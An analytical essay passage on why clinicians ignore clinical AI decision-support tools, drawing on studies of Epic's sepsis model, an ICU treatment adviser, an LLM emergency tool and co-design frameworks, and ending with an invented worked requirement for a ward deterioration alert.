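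Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

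At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 stays, it would catch about 23 of 70 cases and flag about 170 patients who did not have sepsis.

These figures show that the model was inaccurate, which is a different problem from a mismatch of expectations. The evidence of a mismatch is in what caused the inaccuracy and how Epic measured accuracy.

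The model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model was partly detecting that suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that when Kamran and colleagues counted only the predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A developer who compares predictions with final diagnoses would count the later predictions as successes, but the doctor who had ordered the antibiotics would learn nothing new from them.

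This problem also occurs outside Epic. *When Performance is not Enough* (Roller, Budde and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts infections in kidney transplant patients. The number of laboratory values in the record was a good predictor, and doctors order more tests when they are already worried.

A hospital can use timestamps to check whether a tool's alerts arrive before clinicians act. For each correct sepsis alert, it can find the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, and count how often the alert came first. In interviews, clinicians may say that the tool would help someone else. Emergency doctors who tried a diagnostic aid in *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* were reluctant to say it would help them, and they disagreed about whether it was a tool for learners.

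Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes alone and was not "clinically meaningful to a health system or to patients". Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

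The definition of sepsis can greatly change how well a model appears to perform. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The study with the 0.83 AUC defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, but it also took place in a different hospital, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

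Mass General Brigham made a cleaner comparison when it tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model without showing the scores to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The definition used for US hospital quality reporting gave the highest AUC, 0.94, compared with 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research. But when a threshold was chosen for each definition to balance missed cases against false alarms, only 6.8% of flagged patients had sepsis by the quality-reporting definition, compared with 11.4% by Sepsis-3. Fewer than half as many patients meet the quality-reporting definition, so more of the flags are false. A developer who looks at AUC and a nurse who counts false alarms could therefore disagree about which definition the model works best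 under.

The 2021 study did not measure whether clinicians followed the alerts, so it can't show that a mismatch caused them to ignore the model. It does show that hospitals had widely adopted a model that performed poorly by a clinical definition, so a nurse would have had good reason to ignore its alerts.

### What has happened to the model since

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

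The new version's predictions also add more to what clinicians already know. Its correct predictions of sepsis typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is a little less favourable. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC there held up when the researchers counted only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. Some of the model's apparent skill may therefore still depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

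False alarms remain a serious problem, since staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. If clinicians ignore the second version, alert overload is now a more likely reason than redundancy.

By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the new version improves patients' outcomes.

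### Scores without actions, and answers at the wrong time

A correct and surprising prediction can still go unused if clinicians don't know how to act on it. A nurse who learns that a patient's risk is 0.7 may not know whether to call a doctor, repeat a test or keep watching.

Cheng's (2026) *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* summarises a study of an alert that called the rapid response team automatically. The team responded to more patients and fewer patients died, although the association may have other causes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, found a clear distinction between decision-support tools built into hospital workflows and tools that only sent passive alerts. In one of the successful studies, a model prompted clinicians to talk with patients about serious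 illness, and the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

This is suggestive, but the tools in the review also differed in accuracy, patients and purpose. A fair test would give two groups of wards the same score and attach an action to it in only one group. If clinicians open alerts but the logs record no order, call or examination afterwards, that is a sign that the score has no action attached.

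Timing can also make a good prediction useless. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the encounters that met the sepsis criteria had no reliable score before sepsis began for this reason. Clinicians there may reasonably learn not to wait for the tool. A team can find a timing problem by comparing the time of each output with the time of the decision it was supposed to inform.

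### Twenty-four clinicians and a sepsis adviser

The best evidence about why clinicians reject advice comes from Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis cases taken from real records.

The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a published model that learns from past patients which treatments tended to precede survival. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for the next four hours. No one had tested the model in live care, so nobody knew whether following its advice would help patients. The researchers chose cases where the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

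Each participant treated one patient without the model and one with a plain text recommendation. For a third patient, the screen added a SHAP chart. For the fourth, it replaced the chart with a comparison of five possible treatments. The patients came in random order, but the four versions of the screen always appeared in this order.

Participants chose the same treatment as the model 42% of the time when they could see its advice and 33% of the time when they couldn't, so most of the agreement probably wasn't caused by the advice. The small increase could also be due to chance, as there were only 24 decisions for each version of the screen.

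The recordings gave a clearer picture. The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how they had used the advice.

| Group | Clinicians | Decisions the advice did not affect | Decisions changed to match all of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 of 21 | 0 |
| Negotiated with it | 12 | 18 of 36 | 6 |
| Considered it, then accepted or rejected it whole | 3 | 6 of 9 | 3 |
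| Relied on at least part of it every time | 2 | 0 of 6 | 3 |

An ordinary acceptance log would have recorded about 30 agreements in the 72 decisions made with advice. Clinicians changed course to match the whole recommendation in only 12 of those decisions. The log also would not have captured the negotiators, clinicians who might accept the fluids but postpone the vasopressor, or accept both and change the dose. The negotiators rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, while everyone else gave it 2.8 on average.

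Clinicians rejected advice for several reasons that reflect a direct mismatch between the model and clinical practice. The developers of the AI Clinician had divided fluid doses into five levels with roughly equal numbers of past records in each, which is convenient for training a model. But one of the levels was 75 mL over four hours, while the usual guideline dose is around 30 mL per kilogram, or about 2 litres for a person who weighs 70 kg. One clinician said of the smaller dose, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Clinicians were also reluctant to commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they normally give some fluid and check the response within an hour or two.

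An explanation can raise a doubt that it can't settle, as the SHAP chart did for one clinician. The clinician could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice. The chart showed only why the model had put the patient in a particular state, not why the model recommended fluids for patients in that state.

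Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on the seven-point scale when it came with the chart than as plain text, but they didn't follow it noticeably more often. They also found cases harder when they saw the comparison of treatments than when they had no advice. Because the screens always came in the same order, practice or tiredness could account for some of this. Still, a team should be suspicious if clinicians say they like an explanation, spend longer on the case and then do what they would have done without it.

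Some rejections came from missing information rather than a mismatch of expectations, as with the paralysed arm in Zurich. Eleven participants said they would collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded. The model had no access to such findings, and neither did the participants during the study.

Sivaraman and colleagues show that mismatches led clinicians to reject particular pieces of advice, since the clinicians raised their objections while they were deciding. The study doesn't show that a mismatch would make a hospital abandon the tool. The clinicians saw the patients on a screen, the cases made disagreement more likely, and several participants said they would be more willing to trust the model if a clinical trial supported it. The clinicians may also have been right to reject the advice.

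### Eye screening in Thailand

Google tried a deep-learning tool in Thai clinics to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Beede and colleagues published an evaluation of the tool in 2020. Sivaraman and colleagues cite that evaluation as one of two studies in which a deployed tool frustrated clinicians by creating extra work, particularly when it did not complement their expertise.

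A mismatch of expectations could explain that finding, since clinicians gain little from a tool that adds work without adding expertise, but bad integration could explain it equally well. If clinicians would welcome the same result once it took no extra time, the problem was mainly integration. If they would still have little use for it, they and the developers disagree about what the tool is for. Frustration alone doesn't show which problem is present, and frustrated clinicians may keep using a tool.

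### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

A trial at Rambam hospital in Haifa tested Shaked, a tool that uses several large language models (programs that generate text) to suggest diagnoses and treatments. The trial followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in Nature Medicine.

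Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events, but the share of clinicians using the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. The developers had been more optimistic, saying in the American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* that Shaked shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour.

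The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Yesil concludes that fatigue made doctors use the tool less. That is plausible, but hours on shift measure tiredness only indirectly. Doctors late in a shift may also have more patients to look after, or fewer new patients who need a diagnosis. And fatigue within a shift doesn't explain why use fell over the four weeks, unless shifts got longer or the tiredness built up. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned that the tool did little for them.

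If a mismatch is why doctors don't use a tool, use should be low throughout a shift, because output that isn't useful to them at the start won't be useful eight hours later. The fall in use within shifts therefore points to fatigue or workload, while the fall over the study could be a sign of a mismatch. The odds of use were also about three times as high when a radiology consultation was involved, so doctors seem to have wanted help with some tasks and not others.

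The 99 appropriate outputs don't rule out a mismatch. A suggestion can be entirely appropriate and still tell an experienced doctor nothing new.

### Telling the causes apart

Tools often fail for more than one reason. Zając (2024) reviewed the literature for his doctoral thesis, *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI*, and found that the obstacles come from technical and social factors that depend on one another. A team may never be able to work out how much of a failure came from mismatched expectations and how much from bad integration, but the possible causes leave different evidence.

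Poor accuracy is the easiest explanation to check when a tool goes unused. The hospital can test the model on its own patients, using a definition of the outcome that its clinicians accept and counting only predictions made before treatment. If the model fails, there is little point in studying clinicians' attitudes towards it.

**Bad integration** shows up as outputs that don't reach the right person. *Bridging the Gap* describes a tool in a Canadian emergency department that could not exchange data properly with the hospital's other systems. Staff had to print its output and hand it to doctors, and they didn't always do so. The doctors also said the tool handled simple complaints such as a broken leg well but struggled with patients who had several complaints. Better integration might therefore only have given them more reports they didn't need.

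Doctors will sometimes put up with technical faults. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot in which 18 of 28 senior doctors used a tool daily, even though its launch icon was missing for some patients in the first week and it sometimes failed to retrieve documents. Five gave up after trying it.

Comparing sites that use the same tool also helps. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya used a tool in 46.8% of consultations over three months. By the last month, use had reached 81% at one clinic but only 41% at another. A fault common to every copy of the software can't by itself explain that difference, so the team should look at staff, patients, managers and equipment. To explain the adoption patterns, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026),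 in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, combined the tool's logs, which can show where use is low, with data from 42 staff, who can say why.

Alert overload should make clinicians dismiss more of their alerts, including correct ones, as the number per shift rises. Fatigue should show up as a decline over each shift, even when the number of alerts stays the same. The two are hard to separate if the busiest hours always come last, so a team should compare quiet and busy shifts of the same length.

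Decisions about cost are usually made above the level of individual clinicians. A hospital that can't afford a tool won't buy it, or will stop paying for it, which ends its use for everyone at once. Liability is more likely to come up in interviews. The emergency doctors in *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* wanted their diagnostic aid to draw on the patient's record but insisted that its output stay out of the record. They may have worried about liability, though they might also have wanted to keep unreliable suggestions out of the notes.

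A team can test directly whether a mismatch explains low use by fixing it and measuring whether use changes. If clinicians say that a score comes without a recommended action, the team can add one on half of the wards, without changing the model, and compare use. None of the cases described here included that test. Only the sepsis adviser study links mismatches to particular rejections, and it was a simulation. The Epic studies document redundant predictions and a disputed definition of success, but not their effect on use. The Thai and Haifa cases are compatible with a mismatch but also with other explanations. Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because many studies never evaluate a tool in use. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that only 8 of 20 studies evaluated tools in live or prospective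 settings.

### When low use is the right response

Clinicians are sometimes right to ignore a recommendation, because some recommendations are bad. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians in the Kenyan clinics left their notes unchanged in 62% of the 1,469 consultations that reviewers examined. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 consultations, and 67 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. In another 118 consultations, risks in the clinician's original notes were gone from the final version. A campaign to make clinicians accept more of the advice could have increased both the 67 and the 118.

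Using a tool more doesn't guarantee better decisions, even when the model is better than the doctors. In the transplant study by Roller and colleagues, eight doctors estimated patients' risk of infection, first without the model and then with it. The model's AUC was 0.72, and the doctors' was 0.63 without the model and 0.62 with it. Junior doctors improved from 0.58 to 0.64, while senior doctors fell from 0.68 to 0.61. With four doctors in each group, these changes could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the senior doctors would have done better ignoring the dashboard than using it as they did.

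A team should therefore check what clinicians override before trying to reduce the override rate. It can take a sample of recommendations, ask independent clinicians to judge them without seeing what happened next, and compare the override rates for good and bad advice. If clinicians reject 80% of the bad advice and 20% of the good, they are using the tool with some skill and the developers should improve the model. If they reject 80% of both, they probably aren't judging each recommendation on its merits, and the team needs to find out why.

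The table lists the main signs and a next step for each. A sign narrows down the possible causes, and the next step tests them.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts mostly follow orders for tests or treatment | Clinicians already know | Measure accuracy before the first order |
| Clinicians open alerts, but nothing follows | No action attached | Add an action on some wards and compare |
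| Output arrives after the decision | Wrong time | Move the output earlier, or choose a later decision |
| Clinicians study the explanation, then do what they had planned | Doubts the explanation can't settle | Ask what would settle them |
| Developers report success while clinicians report false alarms | Different measures of success | Score the model again by the clinicians' definition |
| Use varies widely between sites with the same tool | Integration or local conditions | Observe the sites with the highest and lowest use |
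| Clinicians dismiss more alerts, good and bad, as numbers rise | Alert overload | Try a higher threshold and count missed cases |
| Use falls during each shift | Fatigue or workload | Compare quiet and busy shifts |
| Clinicians use the tool but keep its output out of the record | Liability, or doubts about quality | Ask who would answer for a mistake |
| Clinicians reject bad advice much more often than good | Sound judgement | Improve the model |

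## Agreeing on the clinical problem and the requirements before building

An intensive-care doctor could have told the developers of the AI Clinician, in one short conversation, that their 75 mL fluid dose was too small. Developers can easily change the dose levels before they train a model, but if they change them afterwards, they have to retrain it. Several groups have proposed procedures for having such conversations early. Most rely on co-design, where developers and future users design the system together from the start.

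### A survey of 31 studies

Gambetti and colleagues based their procedure on a survey of 31 studies in which people evaluated an explainable decision-support tool, all published after 2017 in leading journals and conferences. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more. Clinicians received the tool positively in 20 studies and neutrally in 11.

No study reported a negative reception, which seems implausible given how often clinicians ignore these tools. Many of the researchers were testing their own tools, and about half of the studies relied on questionnaires. As with the sepsis adviser, clinicians who liked an explanation did not always change their decisions. In one "neutral" study, cardiologists became more confident but made the same decisions as before.

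The survey counts 12 studies that gathered clinicians' views before development, but lists only 11. It rates the reception as positive in 5 of those 11 studies, compared with 15 of the other 20. This difference could easily be due to chance, and teams that consult clinicians early may hear more criticism. Still, the survey gives no sign that early consultation makes clinicians like a tool more.

Of the 31 studies, only the one in Zurich documented friction between developers and clinicians. Friction may still be common, because most of the studies collected only clinicians' views.

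Early consultation may also be rarer than the survey suggests. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 hospital tools in *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* and found that only four teams had involved users before designing the tool. Two of those teams had consulted just two people each. Gambetti and colleagues count the Zurich study as early consultation, while Van Dort and colleagues count it as prototype testing.

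### Two tests and four phases

Gambetti and colleagues ask a team to meet two standards. "Human requirement realism" means the team has identified the people with a stake in the tool and what they need from it in this use. A team that assumes nurses want a SHAP chart, without asking any, fails this standard. "Context realism" means the team's evaluation can reliably show how far the tool meets those needs in practice. Even if the team had asked nurses what they need, it would fail this second standard by testing the chart on doctors in a quiet office.

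According to the survey, a smaller mismatch between requirements and use means a smaller sociotechnical gap. The survey gives no way to measure the mismatch, so the two standards work better as questions for a team to discuss than as scores.

The protocol describes the activities in each of its four phases but doesn't prescribe documents, so the last column of the table suggests a record that each phase could produce.

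| Phase | Who takes part | What they do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stakeholders and requirements | Clinicians, developers and hospital managers, plus patients, regulators, insurers and policymakers | State their needs and negotiate where these conflict | List of requirements, with the group that wants each one |
| 2. Shared goal | The same groups | Define the clinical problem and choose measures of success; developers explain the model to everyone else | Problem statement and pass marks |
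| 3. Prototype | Developers build, clinicians try it out | Move from rough sketches to past cases to a nearly finished version | Log of problems and changes |
| 4. Evaluation | Developers and clinicians, with advice on law and ethics | Check accuracy, safety, workload, fit with daily work, and accountability | Results against the pass marks |

In phase 2, the team can take some of its measures from CLIX-M, a 14-item checklist for evaluating explanations. The team then repeats phases 3 and 4 until the tool reaches the pass marks.

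This loop leaves out phase 2, which is a weakness because a prototype can reveal that the team chose the wrong problem. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* proposes a similar sequence of five phases (team, problem, data, interface, validation) and allows a team to return to an earlier phase when users run into a real difficulty. However, the team should not rewrite the problem to suit the data it already has. The team needs at least a technical lead who knows healthcare AI and a practising clinician.

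The same paper shows how specific a statement of intended use can be. Researchers might test a skin cancer tool on "patients with suspicious skin lesions", but a regulator might want the statement to specify that dermatology residents in German university hospitals will use it, with an iPhone X, on patients referred by general practitioners. Someone has to decide these details eventually, and they affect which data the developers should collect.

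### Charting the gap in six blocks

Ehsan and colleagues developed their method mainly by working on tools that companies had already built but employees were ignoring. At a technology company they call SalesCorp, they held two workshops with 28 people each. The participants listed 19 topics that a team should investigate, then cut the list to six because they thought 19 was too many. They also objected to filling in new questionnaires, so the method reuses documents that companies often already have.

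| Block | What the team finds out | Whom it asks | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the data came from and what they can't show | Data scientists, database engineers | Datasheet for the dataset |
| Model | What the model can and can't do | Data scientists, product managers | Model card, a short summary of purpose, performance and limits |
| Explanations | What kinds of explanation the system can give | Developers, users | A published bank of users' questions |
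| Trust | How far users rely on the tool, and why | Users | Surveys and interviews |
| Actionability | What users need in order to act on an explanation | Users | Interviews and design exercises |
| Values | Where the organisation's rules conflict with what individuals expect | Managers, human resources staff, developers, users | Workshops |

The team starts with the block closest to the problem and records a "baseline understanding". Based on what it learns, it moves to other blocks and often returns to earlier ones, where it records an "updated understanding". It stops when it learns nothing new from further visits. By then it should have a map of where users' needs and the system's abilities are closest and furthest apart, and a list of recommended changes.

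The researchers tried the finished method at a cybersecurity company they call SecureCorp. The company had spent $10 million on Atlas, a tool that recommends which openings in a firewall to close. Atlas was 92% accurate, but only about 2% of the workforce used it. After shadowing ten analysts for two weeks, the researchers classified the problem as one of actionability, because the analysts were afraid to act on the recommendations after the company fired a colleague for following a mistaken one.

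That finding led the team to the other blocks. Nobody at SecureCorp could inspect the model because it belonged to a vendor. The developers had also barely documented how they prepared the data. When managers learned this, they renegotiated liability with the vendor to reduce the burden on analysts. The developers also changed the screen so that each recommendation came with a record of what other analysts had done in similar cases, when and why they did it, and what the result was. Use rose to 93% within a month.

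At SalesCorp, 10% of salespeople used Kuro, a tool that recommended prices. The salespeople wanted to know what their colleagues did with its advice. Use rose to 42% after they began recording what they did in a shared spreadsheet, and to 87% once the developers built these notes into Kuro.

In the third case, mental health clinicians tried a prototype that searched patients' social media posts for signs of illness. The clinicians worried about liability if the tool showed a patient getting worse when they could not act, and some had too many patients to review the posts before appointments. There are no figures for the tool's use because it was still a prototype.

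The increases at the two companies are impressive, but neither case had a comparison group. SecureCorp changed its liability terms, training and the screen at about the same time. The liability change alone might have led analysts who had seen a colleague fired to start using Atlas. The researchers also helped carry out the changes they were evaluating. They developed the method partly from the SalesCorp case, so only SecureCorp was a new test of it.

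High use of a tool doesn't show that people rely on it appropriately, and Ehsan and colleagues don't report whether people made better decisions. A record of colleagues' choices could help a junior doctor question a bad alert, but it could also lead the doctor to copy a senior colleague's mistake. A hospital that tries this should include in the record what happened to the earlier patients as well as what the doctors decided.

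Twenty-three SecureCorp employees later discussed the method in a two-day workshop. They found it useful but complained that nobody knew who was responsible for each block. They suggested asking which group had the most to lose if a block went wrong. Some data scientists had also struggled at first to see why anyone else should help discuss the model.

### The FUTURE-AI guideline

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023; final version in the BMJ, 2025) is a guideline for healthcare AI that covers everything from design to monitoring. After seven rounds of voting and discussion, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommended practices, which they organised under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

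Several of the practices belong at the start of a project. Developers should involve the people the tool affects, agree with users whether it needs explanations, and define its intended use, users' requirements and the clinical setting. *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, a review that used the guideline to judge other studies, explains that defining the setting means saying whether the tool is for hospitals, primary care or patients' homes, for rich or poor settings, and for one country or several.

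The guideline addresses the setting in which a tool will be used, which the four-phase protocol leaves out. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiology, notes that hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and computer systems. A requirement that one hospital's staff agreed on may therefore be wrong for another hospital. For example, a ward that takes blood once a day can't use a tool that needs a new blood count every six hours.

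Experts from many fields and countries agreed on these practices while developing FUTURE-AI, but their agreement doesn't show that following the practices makes clinicians more likely to use a tool.

### Redesigning an antidepressant tool

*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) describes the co-design of a tool to help primary care clinicians choose antidepressants. Doctors often find a suitable drug by trial and error, and about a third of patients still have not recovered after trying four.

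Ten clinicians took part in half-hour sessions, spending the first half describing how they chose drugs and the second half reacting to rough designs. The designs showed a "dropout" score for the risk that the patient would stop treatment early, a "stability" score for the chance of staying on the same drug for at least three months, a chart of the factors behind each score, and drug recommendations based on experts' rules. The researchers changed the design after these sessions.

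| What clinicians said | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Treatment depends on patients' preferences, which the record leaves out | Clinicians and patients can edit symptoms and concerns and see the recommendations change |
| A score should come with something to do | For patients in the top quarter of dropout risk, the screen suggests earlier follow-up, slower dose increases or behavioural therapy |
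| They want to compare all the suitable drugs | A grid, similar to a table they already used, replaces the search for a single drug |
| They have no time to judge the model at every appointment | A link to a page about how researchers validated the model replaces the chart of factors |

The sessions also led the researchers to give the dropout score more prominence than the stability score. Some clinicians couldn't think of a use for the stability score, and one worried that a "stable" patient might suffer side effects at home without getting in touch. A developer looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one score to the other.

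Eight clinicians, including four from the first round, then tried the new version. They liked the suggested next steps and the editable symptoms. But the tool gave a high dropout risk to a patient who seemed quite ordinary to them, and it gave favourable ratings to some drugs they would rarely prescribe. This confused the clinicians, and they often abandoned the recommendation. Some asked what had caused the high score.

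So the requirement from the first round was only partly right. Clinicians had little use for the reasons behind a score they expected, but they wanted reasons when a score surprised them. The old chart might not have satisfied them, since it showed correlated factors and they were asking about causes.

The study shows that a few hours with clinicians can change a design a great deal, but not that the new design improves prescribing or increases use, because the patient was fictional and nobody used the tool in a clinic. No patients took part, although involving patients was one of the clinicians' main requests.

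### Asking surgeons about a model that already existed

MySurgeryRisk predicts nine complications of surgery, including sepsis, kidney injury and death within 30 days. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 60,000 patients at one hospital. *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 co-design sessions with 20 surgeons and anesthesiologists at the same hospital. Before seeing the prototype, the participants explained how they would assess an imaginary patient.

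They were enthusiastic, mainly because the tool would fill itself in from the patient's record, whereas the risk calculator they already had required them to type everything in. They also asked for many changes:

- Nearly everyone wanted the tool inside the hospital's Epic record system, because opening a separate program would be a burden.
- They wanted to see which risks they could reduce before the operation, and by how much. One asked what would happen if the patient stopped smoking.
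- They found the screen crowded and wanted a simpler layout, clearer names for the complications and a notice when data were missing.
- They wanted a prediction of whether the patient would go home or to a rehabilitation centre, to help families prepare.
- They wanted to compare the predictions with what later happened to their own patients.

Davidson and colleagues report these requests as the first phase of the work and don't describe a redesigned tool. Developers can simplify a layout in a few days, but answering the question about smoking is much harder because it requires a causal model, as do the "what if" questions in Zurich.

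The participants also found a problem with the training data that a new screen could not fix. The developers had trained the model only on patients who had surgery, so it had no information about similar patients who did not. One participant pointed out that without this information, the tool couldn't help anyone decide whether to operate. Several also doubted the medical histories in Epic, which they said were often wrong or out of date.

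If the developers had held these sessions before training the model, they could have looked for data on patients who did not have surgery, or decided from the start that the tool was for planning care after the decision to operate. But they had already built the model, and the survey by Gambetti and colleagues includes a 2019 study in which doctors tried what appears to be the same tool. Co-design that begins with a finished model can improve the screen, but changing the problem the model addresses then means redoing earlier work.

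### From "predict deterioration" to a requirement both sides can test

None of these procedures includes a full example of a finished requirement, so here is an invented one. A hospital's data team proposes a model to "predict deterioration" on six general wards, with an AUC of at least 0.85. The developers can test whether the model meets that target, but a nurse can't tell from the AUC whether the tool would help.

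The team meets nurses, doctors and a ward manager. A doctor asks what counts as deterioration, and the group settles on an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. A nurse points out that some patients have chosen not to have intensive care, so the team excludes them. According to hospital records, about 14 of these events a week happen without anyone having called for help more than an hour beforehand. The group decides that the tool should find the patients in these cases, since staff are already looking after the others.

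Next they ask who will respond. The ward nurses are too busy, but a rapid response nurse covers all six wards in 12-hour shifts and could spare 45 minutes per shift. Examining a patient takes about 15 minutes, so the nurse can respond to three alerts per shift, or 42 a week. The nurses say they would accept five false alarms for each correct alert. At 42 alerts a week, at least seven must therefore be correct, which is half of the 14 events.

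| Part of the requirement | First version | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deterioration | Unplanned transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest within 12 hours |
| User | Clinicians | The rapid response nurse on duty |
| Moment | In real time | At least one hour before the event, and before anyone has called for help |
| Action | Be aware of the risk | Examine the patient within 30 minutes, then call a doctor, set a time for another check, or record no concern |
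| Time available | Not stated | 15 minutes per alert and 45 minutes per shift |
| Tolerable false alarms | As few as possible | Five for each correct alert, with no more than 42 alerts a week in total |
| Cases caught | High accuracy | At least 7 of the 14 a week |

Both sides can now test the requirement. The developers run the model for eight weeks without showing anyone the alerts and count how many of about 112 events it catches. If it catches half, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, so the group should decide in advance how close to the requirement the result must be. The nurse responds to a few practice alerts on real shifts during the same period. If each examination takes 25 minutes instead of 15, the nurse has time for only one full examination per shift, and the hospital must either find more staff time or accept fewer alerts.

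Suppose only four of the model's 42 weekly alerts are correct. The other 38 are false alarms, more than nine for each correct alert, so the model fails even if its AUC is 0.85. The developers can try to improve it, or the group can look for a smaller set of patients in whom it works better. They shouldn't quietly relax the definition of deterioration until the model passes.

The silent run matters because false alarms are harder to identify once the tool is live. If an alert leads a nurse to examine a patient in time to prevent a transfer to intensive care, the records will show an alert with no event after it, just as they would for a false alarm.

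The resulting document fits on one page. The ward manager signs for the 45 minutes, the nurses sign for the action, and the lead developer signs for the model's performance.

### Objections to co-design

Co-design takes time, and many developers have little incentive to spend it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that pressure to publish quickly discourages academic researchers from building teams with clinicians. But the time needed varies a lot. The antidepressant study used 18 half-hour slots, or nine hours of clinicians' time, while the work at SecureCorp took a year and a half. Nine hours is little compared with the time it takes to build a tool that nobody wants, so lack of time is a better argument against a long project than against a few early interviews.

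The objection that co-design draws mainly on people who are willing to take part is harder to answer. Someone who distrusts AI or can't leave the ward is unlikely to volunteer for a workshop. Van Dort and colleagues found no clear explanation of how participants were recruited in five of the 11 studies they reviewed. The MySurgeryRisk researchers deliberately chose people from different specialties and career stages, but all 20 were doctors at an academic hospital that does AI research, and 19 were white. The researchers stopped when new sessions raised no new points, but people who didn't take part might have raised others.

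Developers can reduce this problem by going where people work. The researchers at SecureCorp learned about the fired analyst by shadowing and interviewing staff who were avoiding the tool. A hospital could do the same on a night shift, and could pay for cover so that busy nurses can attend a session. It could also use its records to find clinicians who ignore existing alerts and invite them.

Co-design can also entrench current practice. Clinicians tend to ask for tools that suit the way they already work, which may be part of the problem. The surgeons used their existing calculator mostly for patients they already thought were at high risk. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which doctors consistently gave lower risk estimates than MySurgeryRisk, and the model was more accurate for every complication except cardiovascular ones. If surgeons opened a tool only when they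 were already worried, the tool would not help patients whose risk they underestimate.

Clinicians can decide what the tool is for and what happens after an alert without deciding which predictions are correct. This is a better reply to the objection than the usual one, that a tool nobody uses can't improve practice either. The usual reply is true, but it would also justify a tool that only confirms what clinicians already believe. In the invented example, the nurses set the number of alerts and the response, but an alert counts only if it comes before anyone has called for help, so the tool has to add something new. The team should also agree on what to do when a prediction seems wrong, because that was when clinicians gave up on the antidepressant tool.

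Co-design seems worth doing despite these objections, as long as the team tests clinicians' requests. In the antidepressant study, for example, a request that made sense in the first round caused trouble in the second.

### Has any framework raised adoption?

No controlled study has shown that any of these frameworks makes clinicians more likely to use a tool. Gambetti and colleagues propose their protocol without testing it on a tool, and FUTURE-AI is based on expert agreement. The best figures, from Ehsan and colleagues, are before-and-after results from a sales team and a cybersecurity company.

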